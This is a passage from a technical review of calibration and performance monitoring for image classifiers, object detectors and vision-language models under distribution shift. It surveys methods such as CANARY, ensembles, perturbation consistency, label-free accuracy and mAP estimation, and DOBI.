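Those classifiers were ResNets, a design from 2015. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and found a different pattern in the newer ones. They were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, which implies an average confidence of about 77%. As the researchers corrupted the photographs more heavily, the newer networks became less accurate, but their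 calibration error fell.

Distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six networks. This worsened calibration in older networks that started out overconfident and improved it in newer ones that started out underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers later collected using the original procedure, the ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones.

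Newer networks are therefore well calibrated under shift partly because two errors cancel out, and a developer who corrects the first error loses the benefit. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of corruption. The pattern also did not carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues adapted four networks to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration error rose along with the error rate in all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suspect that the pattern on ImageNet comes from pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs rather than from the networks' design.

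Artificial corruptions only approximate the changes a deployed system encounters. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers built on foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of images) were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. Averaging three networks improved calibration further.

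For a single network, the most effective remedy was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for calibration, about one for every ten. This helped even when the task was reading X-rays. No class is right for a photograph of a texture, so fitting to these images presumably lowers confidence for everything. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. With ensembles, adding the textures often made the results worse.

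*TrustMix* (2026) presents a correction that needs only familiar images. On the most heavily corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it had or tied for the lowest calibration error. Its results were less consistent on the average of −log(*p*), the usual training loss.

### When the picture is sharp but the object is new

Corruption tends to lower confidence, but Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a change that lowers it much less. They trained networks to recognize broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", from some subtypes and then tested them on others. The images were as clear as before, and the right answer was still a class the network knew. A driving system faces a similar change if it has learned "bicycle" from ordinary bicycles and then meets a cargo bike.

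On 25 categories from ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was 91.0% accurate on the subtypes it was trained on and 60.7% accurate on new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Su and colleagues then corrupted images of the familiar subtypes until the network lost the same amount of accuracy. Averaged over four sets of categories, confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 on the new subtypes. A monitor that detects drops in confidence therefore gets a weaker signal from new content than from poor images, even when both reduce accuracy equally.

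Confidence also became worse at separating correct predictions from errors. Its AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on three of the image collections, and by 0.05 on a collection of plant and animal photographs, where the networks had trained on thousands of species and lost less accuracy. Recalibration on the familiar subtypes only partly closed the calibration gap. Standard scores for detecting unfamiliar images flagged the new subtypes only weakly. Most of these networks were trained from scratch, and pretraining on ImageNet reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

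### What a single confidence number leaves out

One response is to look inside the network for evidence that the softmax score discards. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 features just before its last layer. The last layer turns these into 1,000 raw outputs, one for each ImageNet class, and the top softmax score reduces those outputs to one number. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* argues that this number is locally insensitive to 767 of the 768 directions in which the features can change.

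On a hillside, height depends on two coordinates. At any point, only one direction is the steepest, and a small step at right angles to it follows the contour and leaves the height unchanged. The softmax score depends on 768 coordinates, but there is still only one steepest direction. A small step along any of the 767 independent directions at right angles to it barely changes the score.

The figure is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because the steepest direction differs from image to image and a large step in any direction can change the score. Most of the 767 directions may also be unrelated to whether the label is right. Experiments are needed to establish whether these directions contain the extra information they could hold.

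Earlier methods measured how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and on their own they usually ranked errors less well than softmax. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* attributes this to such distances mostly measuring how clearly an image belongs to one class and not another, which the softmax score already measures. In one test on ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved the distance's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, but the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points when the researchers combined the distance with softmax.

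Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the overlapping part before it measures the distance:

1. It takes the features of all training images that the network labels correctly, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, and removes those. For ViT-B/16, 256 directions remain.
2. For a new image, it computes the same remainder and measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
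3. It converts this distance into a typicality score, the share of correctly labelled validation images that lie farther out. A score of 0.02 means that only 2% of them are more unusual. It converts the softmax score in the same way, into the share of those validation images with a softmax score no higher.
4. It combines the two shares using a weight *w* chosen on ordinary validation images.

The last step uses logarithms:

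$$S = w \ln(\text{softmax share}) + (1-w)\ln(\text{typicality})$$

Suppose *w* is 0.9. An image with a softmax share of 0.60 and a typicality of 0.50 scores −0.53. Another has a higher softmax share, 0.70, but a typicality of only 0.02, so it scores −0.71. The second image's prediction would count as more reliable on softmax alone, but CANARY rates it as less reliable because the image's features are unusual for the class that the network chose.

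The researchers tested five ImageNet networks on 77 altered or unusual image sets each: 15 corruptions at five strengths, one collection of photographs that are hard for classifiers, and one of drawings and other renditions. Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the lowest area possible at the network's accuracy. CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 of the 385 settings by this measure, and in 379 by AUROC, where it never trailed by more than 0.0002. The table gives averages for three of the networks, with the excess area multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

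| Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, CANARY | Excess area, softmax | Excess area, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

The count of 382 gives a more favorable impression than these averages because it includes settings with a tiny gain. The 385 settings are also far from independent trials, since most are different strengths of the same 15 corruptions. The count does show that adding CANARY to softmax is very unlikely to do noticeable harm. Other distance methods lack this property. TrustScore, for instance, matched or beat softmax on the main measure in only 130 settings and lost 0.13 AUROC in its worst setting.

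CANARY is safe largely because it relies mostly on softmax. It gave softmax a weight of 0.95 for networks whose softmax scores already ranked errors well and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose scores ranked errors least well and which gained the most. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the one with the weaker softmax ranking gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC across the shifted sets, and the other gained 0.08. A developer can therefore estimate the benefit in advance from ordinary validation images. CANARY adds little overhead, taking about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card and storing 0.6 GB of features for ImageNet.

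CANARY still cannot detect an error when an altered image looks typical of the wrong class, because the image's remainder is then typical too.

### Disagreement among networks and repeated runs

Networks that start from different random numbers and train on the same images give similar answers on those images because the labels are the same. Training doesn't force them to agree on other images, so disagreement can reveal that an image is unfamiliar. Suppose five networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20. The first network's output alone would indicate near-certainty, but the average is 0.66. A monitor can also use the disagreement directly, for instance by counting how many networks chose the winning class. In this example, the count is three of five if the last two networks gave another class a higher probability.

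Monte Carlo dropout gets its varied answers by running a single network repeatedly, so there is no need to train several. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues on distorted photographs, confident answers from ensembles and dropout were right more often than confident answers from plain softmax.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks that learned from the same images can share a mistake. If no training image showed a cargo bike, all the networks may call it a car. The networks also need to be separate. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested ensembles that reduce computation by training five last layers on one shared network. Averaging the five layers' outputs gave an AUROC of 0.854 for separating errors from correct predictions, against 0.851 for a single layer.

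Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrating each network before averaging gave lower calibration error under shift than calibrating the finished ensemble, though calibrating the ensemble often gave lower error on familiar images. Averaging networks that disagree lowers confidence, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks tends to be somewhat underconfident on familiar images. This probably gives it the same margin against overconfidence under shift that Hekler and colleagues found in newer single networks.

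### Stability under small changes to the image

A monitor can also alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes, since a label that flips after such a small change seems less trustworthy. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests this idea with six mild alterations: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Its consistency score is higher when more of the alterations leave the label unchanged and when the confidence moves less.

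The researchers first prove a limit on when a label can flip. Take the lead of the top class over the runner-up in the raw outputs, and call the overall size of the change in the raw outputs the displacement (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A flip is possible only if

$$\text{lead} \le \sqrt{2} \times \text{displacement}$$

If the raw outputs are 4, 2 and 0, the first leads the second by 2. The label can flip only when another output at least equals the first. The smallest displacement that makes this possible lowers the first output by 1 and raises the second by 1, so both become 3. Its size is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the lead of 2 is $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the displacement.

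Whether a label survives thus depends on the lead and the displacement, and the monitor can measure the lead before altering the image. The stability check can add information only if wrong answers tend to move more, or less, than right answers with the same raw outputs. Among unaltered images with similar leads, displacement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.515, close to guessing.

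The error-ranking results are consistent with this. Over 16 combinations of network and image collection, the consistency score had an average AUROC of 0.819, against 0.876 for the top softmax score, and it scored lower in all 16. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among answers with a softmax score of at least 0.90, where a second signal would be most useful, the share of alterations that kept the label had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the plain lead.

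Averaging the softmax values over altered copies of an image works better than counting flips. On 14 networks trained for CIFAR-10, the average over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax on the original image. On another group of 13 networks, the two methods tied. Averaging can improve the probability estimates, whereas counting flips mostly duplicates the information in the lead.

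The consistency score did help on noisy images, beating the lead by 0.05 to 0.11 of AUROC on four kinds of noise, but it did worse than the lead by about 0.04 on blurred images. The networks were also most overconfident on noisy images, with average confidence 0.38 above accuracy. Light blur was the single alteration that best separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the lead. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

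But a deployed monitor cannot easily use this. The researchers trained a small model to combine consistency with confidence, and its gain on noisy images depended on which labelled examples it had learned from:

| Training examples for the combined score | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Unaltered images only | 0.009 |
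| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |

Operators could benefit if they know that a camera produces noisy images at night and have labelled some of those images, but they get almost no benefit if they don't know what will go wrong. Deliberately manipulated images can also cause confident errors.

The proof has a more practical use that needs no labels and no altered copies of the new image. The developer measures displacements on a set of calibration images and sets a threshold, so that the prediction for an image whose lead exceeds it has a guaranteed low chance of flipping. With the permitted rate set at 5%, the method certified 23% of images on average. The network was right on 98.9% of these and on 82.6% of the others. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. The method certified fewer than 1% of corrupted images, so it gave little false assurance in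 that test.

A stable answer can still be wrong. In one test collection, which has four classes of retinal scans, drusen (deposits under the retina) made up 8% of the training images. A network with a newly trained last layer recognized only 12% of the drusen scans in a test set with equal numbers of each class, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. It had learned that drusen were rare, and small alterations to a scan don't change that learned bias. Averaged over several networks, adjusting the raw outputs for the true class frequencies raised the share of drusen scans recognized from 14% to 53%.

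### Models that state their confidence in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. It generates the answer in short pieces called tokens and assigns each a probability. A user can get a confidence score by asking the model how sure it is, or a developer can get one by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on photographs of food. The models had to choose the right dish from four options. Each answered about 100 questions on undamaged photographs and about 100 on each of 18 degraded versions. The degraded versions covered compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and low resolution, each at three levels.

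Both kinds of confidence looked well calibrated in most conditions, with an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.12, mainly because the models were almost always right and their confidence was always high. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In the darkest photographs, its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below guessing, but its stated confidence still averaged 0.87. The ECE there was 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for token probability. In a separate run, temperature scaling fitted on undamaged photographs reduced the ECE on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756.

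The ranking results for Qwen2-VL differ more between the two scores:

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderately dark | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Very dark | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first row rests on about one wrong answer, so it is weak evidence. Strong glare caused about 13 errors and is a better test. Token probability did better there too, although the 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.80 to 0.98 against 0.55 to 0.83). SmolVLM mostly failed to give a usable confidence figure in a short pilot, and its token probabilities ranked errors less reliably. In the darkest photographs, SmolVLM's accuracy fell to 0.42, and neither model's token probability was clearly better than chance at finding the errors. Ferdous therefore recommends token probability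 for mild degradation and, where severe darkness is possible, a separate check of the image before the model runs.

Larger models have shown similar calibration problems. Ferdous describes a 2025 study in which Borszukovszki and colleagues gave GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus images with noise, blur and compression. Calibration error grew as the damage became more severe, and the models remained overconfident throughout. Models that refused to answer more often were better calibrated. The developers of these models did not provide token probabilities, so the study could test only stated confidence. According to *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), the evidence on whether stated confidence improves with model size is contested.

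Training can target stated confidence directly. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to output separate confidence scores for its visual perception and its reasoning, then combines them with the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score. For example, a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 combine to 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60. The combined confidence should therefore be low when the model cannot make out the picture, even if its reasoning is sound.

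A stated confidence score can warn of errors only if it depends on how the model interpreted the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests this by varying parts of the written description and reasoning that come before the score. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, the distribution of visual confidence scores hardly changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. After VL-Calibration training, the share rose to about 70% to 79%. A model's average calibration could therefore improve while its stated confidence remained largely unconnected to its account of the image.

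### Declining to answer

Some questions can't be answered from an image because something blocks the view or the scene is too dark. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) introduced the Visibility Benchmark, which tests whether models can tell what a photograph shows. Tripathi photographed 100 scenes, and photographed each again after one small physical change, such as moving an object that blocked the view. The model must either judge a claim like "the metal key blade is visible" true or false or abstain, and must state its confidence.

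The benchmark uses "calibration" to mean a ranking measure, based on whether the most confident answers are more accurate than the answers overall. It does not report calibration error. A score of zero means that stated confidence does not help rank the answers, and a negative score means that less confident answers tend to be more accurate. The table shows the six commercial models, each tested on 300 questions between January and March 2026.

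| Model | Abstentions | Accuracy when answering | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78 | 85.1% | 0.237 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 83.1% | 0.144 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 80.4% | 0.394 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 79.4% | −0.106 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 68.4% | 0.374 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 58.9% | 0.192 |

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its stated confidence separated correct answers from errors. The two Gemini models were almost equally accurate, but stated confidence was useful for finding errors in one and slightly misleading in the other. Claude Opus 4.5 made many more mistakes than GPT-4o, but its confidence was better at separating them from correct answers. Three smaller open models had ranking scores between 0.018 and 0.087, so their stated confidence was nearly useless for this purpose.

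GPT-5 abstained far more often than the other commercial models. It gave 15 fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o but also 47 fewer right ones. All 300 questions had a definite answer that a careful person could read from the photograph, so abstaining was never the correct response. The benchmark also contains questions that nobody could answer from the picture, but Tripathi left them out of the main results, so those results do not show whether a model abstains when it should.

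## Precision as the share of detections that are correct

Detection precision describes a set of outputs, unlike a confidence score, which describes only one. Developers measure precision on labelled images before deployment, and the result holds only for the threshold and conditions of that test.

Changing the threshold changes a detector's precision even on a fixed set of images. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran a small person detector, YOLOv10-Nano, on 85,800 versions of ordinary photographs, most of them degraded. Lowering the threshold from 0.264 to 0.175 reduced precision from 0.89 to 0.82, raised recall from 0.51 to 0.56, and almost doubled false alarms per image, from 0.15 to 0.29.

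Precision also depends on how many objects there are to find. If *n* is the average number of objects per image, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n \times \text{recall}}{n \times \text{recall} + \text{false alarms per image}}$$

In BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, there are about 2.87 people per image on city streets by day and 0.09 on highways at night. A detector that finds half of the people and makes 0.15 false alarms per image in both places would have a precision of 0.91 in the city and 0.23 on the highway. More than three quarters of its highway detections would be false, even though it finds the same share of people there as in the city.

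Recall and false alarms also change with conditions, though not always as expected. Becker and colleagues measured how far the detector's performance curves for vehicles in BDD100K moved from those for clear days. On their scale, two samples from the same conditions differed by up to 0.44. Clear nights moved the curves by 1.88, but overcast skies, rain and snow in daytime moved them by only 0.41 to 0.50, hardly more than chance.

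### Estimating precision by adding up the scores

If the confidence scores are calibrated, a monitor can estimate precision without labels. For example, if five detections have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the expected number of correct ones is the sum, 3.5, so the expected precision is 3.5/5 = 0.70. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes the last detection and increases the estimate to 3.1/4, or about 0.78.

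The precision figure for a single image is rough. If the errors are independent, the number of correct detections has a standard deviation of 0.94, so the precision is 0.70 ± 0.19. With 500 detections in the same proportions, the margin shrinks to 0.02. But errors in one scene are rarely independent, because the same fog or glare affects every box.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the scores are still calibrated under present conditions and for the user's definition of "correct". Scores calibrated for boxes with an IoU of 0.5 will be too high for a robot gripper that needs 0.75. If every score in the example is 0.10 too high, the true expected precision is 0.60, and the error can't be detected from the calculation itself.

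Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, tested the equivalent calculation for classifiers, which estimates accuracy as the average top softmax score. Even after temperature scaling on familiar images, the estimate was off by an average of 8.5 percentage points on corrupted ImageNet photographs, and by 22 to 30 points on four collections containing new subtypes of known categories.

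Confidence-based estimates usually make a detector look more accurate than it is. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that they understate a detector's error rate in use, and Li and colleagues attribute part of this bias to class imbalance.

The second premise is that the sum covers every reported detection. Averaging only the four most confident boxes gives 0.78, which overstates the precision of all five. Software can also drop boxes before their confidences are added up. Becker and colleagues stored at most 300 detections per image, and 44% of the BDD100K images reached that limit. But the dropped boxes all scored below 0.008, far under any ordinary threshold, so this premise is much easier to satisfy than the first.

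### Missed objects have no score

The sum estimates how many of the reported boxes are correct. Recall also depends on how many objects are present, which the scores don't measure. With the same five boxes and scores, the expected recall is 3.5/4, or 0.88, if the scene in the example holds four objects, but 0.35 if it holds ten.

In the extreme case, the detector outputs no boxes. There is then no low score to trigger a warning, and the output is the same whether the road is empty or the detector has missed a child.

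*Failing to Learn* (2017), an early study of self-driving cars, looked only for missed objects, partly because detectors at that time missed far more objects than they falsely detected. Test drivers also notice false detections more easily than missed objects, because the car brakes or swerves for no apparent reason.

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, identified five ways a component inside a detector can lose an object. The mix of causes differed significantly between standard photo collections and footage from robots. A monitor trained to recognize misses in the standard collections may therefore fail to recognize those that occur in use.

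### Estimating accuracy for a batch of images

Missed objects lower a detector's mAP, so a monitor that could estimate mAP directly would account for them. Methods for estimating mAP grew out of work on estimating the accuracy of classifiers.

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, treated a whole set of images as one data point:

1. They made between 1,600 and 3,000 altered copies of a labelled set of images, each with new backgrounds and three further changes, such as rotation or different brightness.
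2. They ran the classifier on every copy and recorded its accuracy, which they could do because the labels still applied.
3. They measured how far each copy's internal features lay from those of the training images.
4. They fitted a regression from this distance to accuracy and applied it to unlabelled sets.

The distance in the third step is the Fréchet distance:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

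The first term measures how far the average features ($\mu$) have moved, and the second measures how much their spread and correlations ($\Sigma$) have changed. Across the altered copies, accuracy fell as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91.

Using the distance alone could give misleading estimates on real collections. For photographs from the Caltech collection, the regression estimated an accuracy of 80% when the true figure was 93%. These photographs have plain backgrounds, which makes them unlike the training images but easy to classify. A small neural network that also received the average and spread of the individual features did better, estimating 89%. Its typical error was 1.5 points on two collections of digits and 3.0 points on three of photographs. Deng and Zheng point out that if a new set contained only unfamiliar classes, the method would still produce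 an accuracy figure, but it would be wrong.

They also tried counting the share of images with a top softmax score above a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, this estimate was off by 1.5 points on the photographs, half the neural network's error, but by 18 points on the digits. Choosing the right threshold would have required labels.

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled images from familiar conditions to set the threshold so that the share of images scoring above it equals the measured accuracy. Accuracy on the ten images used earlier to explain the AUROC was 80%, so two of them must score below the threshold. Any value between 0.66 and 0.74 would work, such as 0.70. If 35 of 100 new images then score below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

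In the example, the number of images below the 0.70 threshold matches the number of errors, but the method does not identify which images are wrong. One of the two images below the threshold has the right label, and the second error scored 0.85.

The table compares the two ways of using confidence, both after temperature scaling. The figures are average errors in percentage points for one network design, and the thresholded version uses entropy as its score.

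| New images | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| 17 animal categories, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 17 animal categories, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 object categories, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

Thresholding helped in every case, but errors of 11 to 18 points on new subtypes are too large for most safety decisions. Another estimate, the share of images on which two separately trained networks disagree, was off by 24 points on the new animal subtypes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* notes that agreement can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong.

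Garg and colleagues also proved that no estimation method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a camera's images start to show twice as many dark shapes at the roadside. The extra shapes could be pedestrians in dark coats or rubbish bags on collection day. If the images look the same in both cases, any estimate computed from them is also the same, but a detector that reports "pedestrian" is right in the first case and wrong in the second. An estimator therefore has to assume something about what has changed.

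According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual assumption is that the mix of images has changed but the relation between an image and its label has not. Under that assumption, a monitor can calculate accuracy from labelled images by giving more weight to those that resemble current ones. According to the radar study, methods that compare only overall class proportions miss errors that cancel out. If a detector labels equal numbers of pedestrians as cyclists and cyclists as pedestrians, the totals stay the same.

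### From accuracy to mAP

*Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) applies the idea to detectors. Its method runs the detector with and without random parts switched off and predicts mAP from how much the boxes move.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, avoid the second run by using the many candidate boxes that a detector produces before its clean-up step. They compute two scores. The first is high when a confident final box overlaps candidates that are also confident, and it goes with a high mAP. The second is high when a low-confidence final box closely matches the area covered by its candidates. It goes with a low mAP because the detector has placed many boxes where there is probably no object.

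Yoo and colleagues used altered images from several collections to fit a regression that predicts mAP from these scores, then tested it on 250 unaltered images from a collection not used in the fitting. The table gives the typical error in mAP points, averaged over four detectors and two ways of altering the images.

| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.3 | 6.0 |
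| Average thresholded confidence | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Box stability | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Candidate boxes (Yoo and colleagues) | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Thresholding had almost no advantage over a plain average here, possibly because neither can account for objects without a box. An error of 4.6 points is also large given that the mAP of the altered vehicle sets ranged only from near 0 to about 40. The estimate could still show that a detector has lost half its usual performance, but a drop of a few points would be within the error.

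### Predicting failures frame by frame

A car needs a warning about the current frame, so waiting for a batch of 250 images takes too long. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained a monitor to predict when the mAP of a single frame is low.

The researchers ran a detector on labelled frames it had not been trained on, computed the mean average precision (mAP) for each frame, and marked the frames with the lowest values as failures. They then calculated the average, maximum and standard deviation of each channel's activity in the last layer of the detector's image-processing network, and trained a small classifier to predict failure from these values.

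On KITTI, another driving-image dataset, the monitor for the smaller of two detectors reached an AUROC of 0.902, while the average confidence of the boxes scored above 0.5 reached only 0.320. An AUROC below 0.5 means that frames with higher average confidence were more likely to be failures. This can happen when a detector reports one obvious car and misses everything else.

The researchers had expected crowded frames to fail, but using a high number of confident boxes to predict failure gave an AUROC of 0.128, which suggests that the failures were mostly frames with few such boxes. Using a low number to predict failure would give an AUROC of 0.87, almost as good as the internal features. On BDD100K, it would give only 0.63, against 0.820 for the internal features.

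Performance in a new setting varied widely. When the researchers trained the detector and monitor on KITTI and tested them on BDD100K, the AUROC was 0.856 for the smaller detector. When they trained on BDD100K and tested on KITTI, it was 0.696 for the smaller detector and 0.587 for the larger one. In that last case, the monitor flagged 81% of the failing frames, but an AUROC of 0.587 implies that it also flagged at least 28% of the good frames, and probably many more.

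A low mAP is also an imperfect definition of failure. If a detector finds 19 of 20 cars and every pedestrian, with no false detections, the frame's mAP is 0.975, even though the missed car may be the one ahead. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) therefore counts a frame as an error if the detector misses even one labelled object. Its monitor combines features from four internal layers of the detector, because earlier layers may keep traces of small or partly hidden objects that the last layer has lost. The paper compares this monitor with a classifier trained on the detector's confidence scores.

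| Detector and images | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, internal layers | Error frames missed, confidence | Error frames missed, internal layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.912 | 18% | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.842 | 31% | 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.805 | 42% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.716 | 17% | 3% |

Confidence did far better here than in the earlier study, probably because a trained classifier, unlike a plain average, can learn which patterns of scores go with a miss. On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light, the two methods ranked frames almost equally well. The large differences in how many error frames they missed there probably come mostly from where each method's alarm threshold happened to fall.

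### DOBI: estimating precision and recall at every threshold

Each method so far produces one number, either an accuracy, an mAP or a probability of failure. Detector Operating Behavior Inference (DOBI), published by Becker and colleagues in November 2026, estimates recall, false alarms and precision at every threshold from one unlabelled image.

The researchers took photographs of people from COCO, a large labelled collection, and applied 17 kinds of degradation, including noise, blur, fog, snow, compression and pixelation, each at three fairly strong levels. The undamaged originals made an 18th condition. For each condition, they ran the detector on all the images and recorded recall, precision, false alarms per image, and the share of all false candidate boxes that passed the threshold, at each of 201 thresholds.

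These curves are the training targets, and all images in a condition share them. An easy foggy photograph and a hard one, for example, both have the average curves for fog as targets. The monitor is a small network that receives a summary of the detector's activity at three internal levels. It predicts the curves at 16 thresholds and joins the points smoothly. Its design prevents predicted recall and false alarms from rising as the threshold rises, but allows predicted precision to rise or fall.

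When an image could belong to several conditions, the best prediction is a weighted mixture of their curves:

$$\hat{B}(\tau) = \sum_w p(w \mid z)\, B_w(\tau)$$

Here $B_w(\tau)$ is the detector's performance in condition $w$ at threshold $\tau$, and $p(w \mid z)$ is the probability of $w$ given the internal activity $z$. For example, if the activity gives one condition a probability of 70% and another 30%, and precision at some threshold is 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second, the predicted precision is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.81$. If the activity carried no information about the condition, the prediction would be the average over all 18 conditions.

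That average served as the baseline. Its precision-recall curves were off by an average of 0.128 on new images, and DOBI reduced this error to 0.054. A version of DOBI given only statistics of the confidence scores did little better than the baseline. Averaged over three types of curve, its error was 0.109, compared with 0.121 for the baseline and 0.044 for the full method. In this test, most of the useful information came from the detector's internal activity and very little from the scores.

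### What the estimated curves are good for

Becker and colleagues used the predicted curves to choose a threshold for each image, aiming for the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table shows five of the 18 conditions. The fixed threshold is 0.264, the best one for undamaged validation images.

| Condition | Best threshold | F1, fixed threshold | F1, DOBI |
|---|---|---|---|
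| Undamaged | 0.272 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Fog | 0.277 | 0.810 | 0.806 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.484 |
| Glass blur | 0.079 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Pixelation | 0.048 | 0.354 | 0.410 |

The macro F1, the mean over all 18 conditions, rose from 0.641 to 0.660. The best possible threshold for each condition would have given 0.662. But about two thirds of the gain did not require a monitor, because a single lower threshold of 0.175 for all images reached 0.654.

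All of the improvement in F1 came from finding more people. Recall over all images rose from 0.51 to 0.57, while precision fell from 0.89 to 0.80 and false alarms more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. The higher F1 may not justify the extra false alarms in a car that brakes at every one.

An operator can also use the same curves to get the highest recall within a limit on false alarms. With the limit set at 0.1 per image, the raw predictions were too optimistic, and relying on them exceeded the limit in about ten of the 18 conditions. After the researchers added a safety margin, chosen on labelled validation images, the method stayed within the limit in all 18. Its recall was 0.46, compared with 0.44 for a fixed threshold that also met the limit.

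### The limits of DOBI

DOBI uses a single image to estimate how well the detector performs in that image's condition, meaning on images degraded in a similar way. Using the same threshold for every image in a condition worked as well as choosing one for each image, with macro F1 scores of 0.661 and 0.660 respectively. An estimated recall of 0.5 therefore means that the detector misses about half of the people in images degraded like the one tested. It is not evidence that the detector missed anyone in that particular image.

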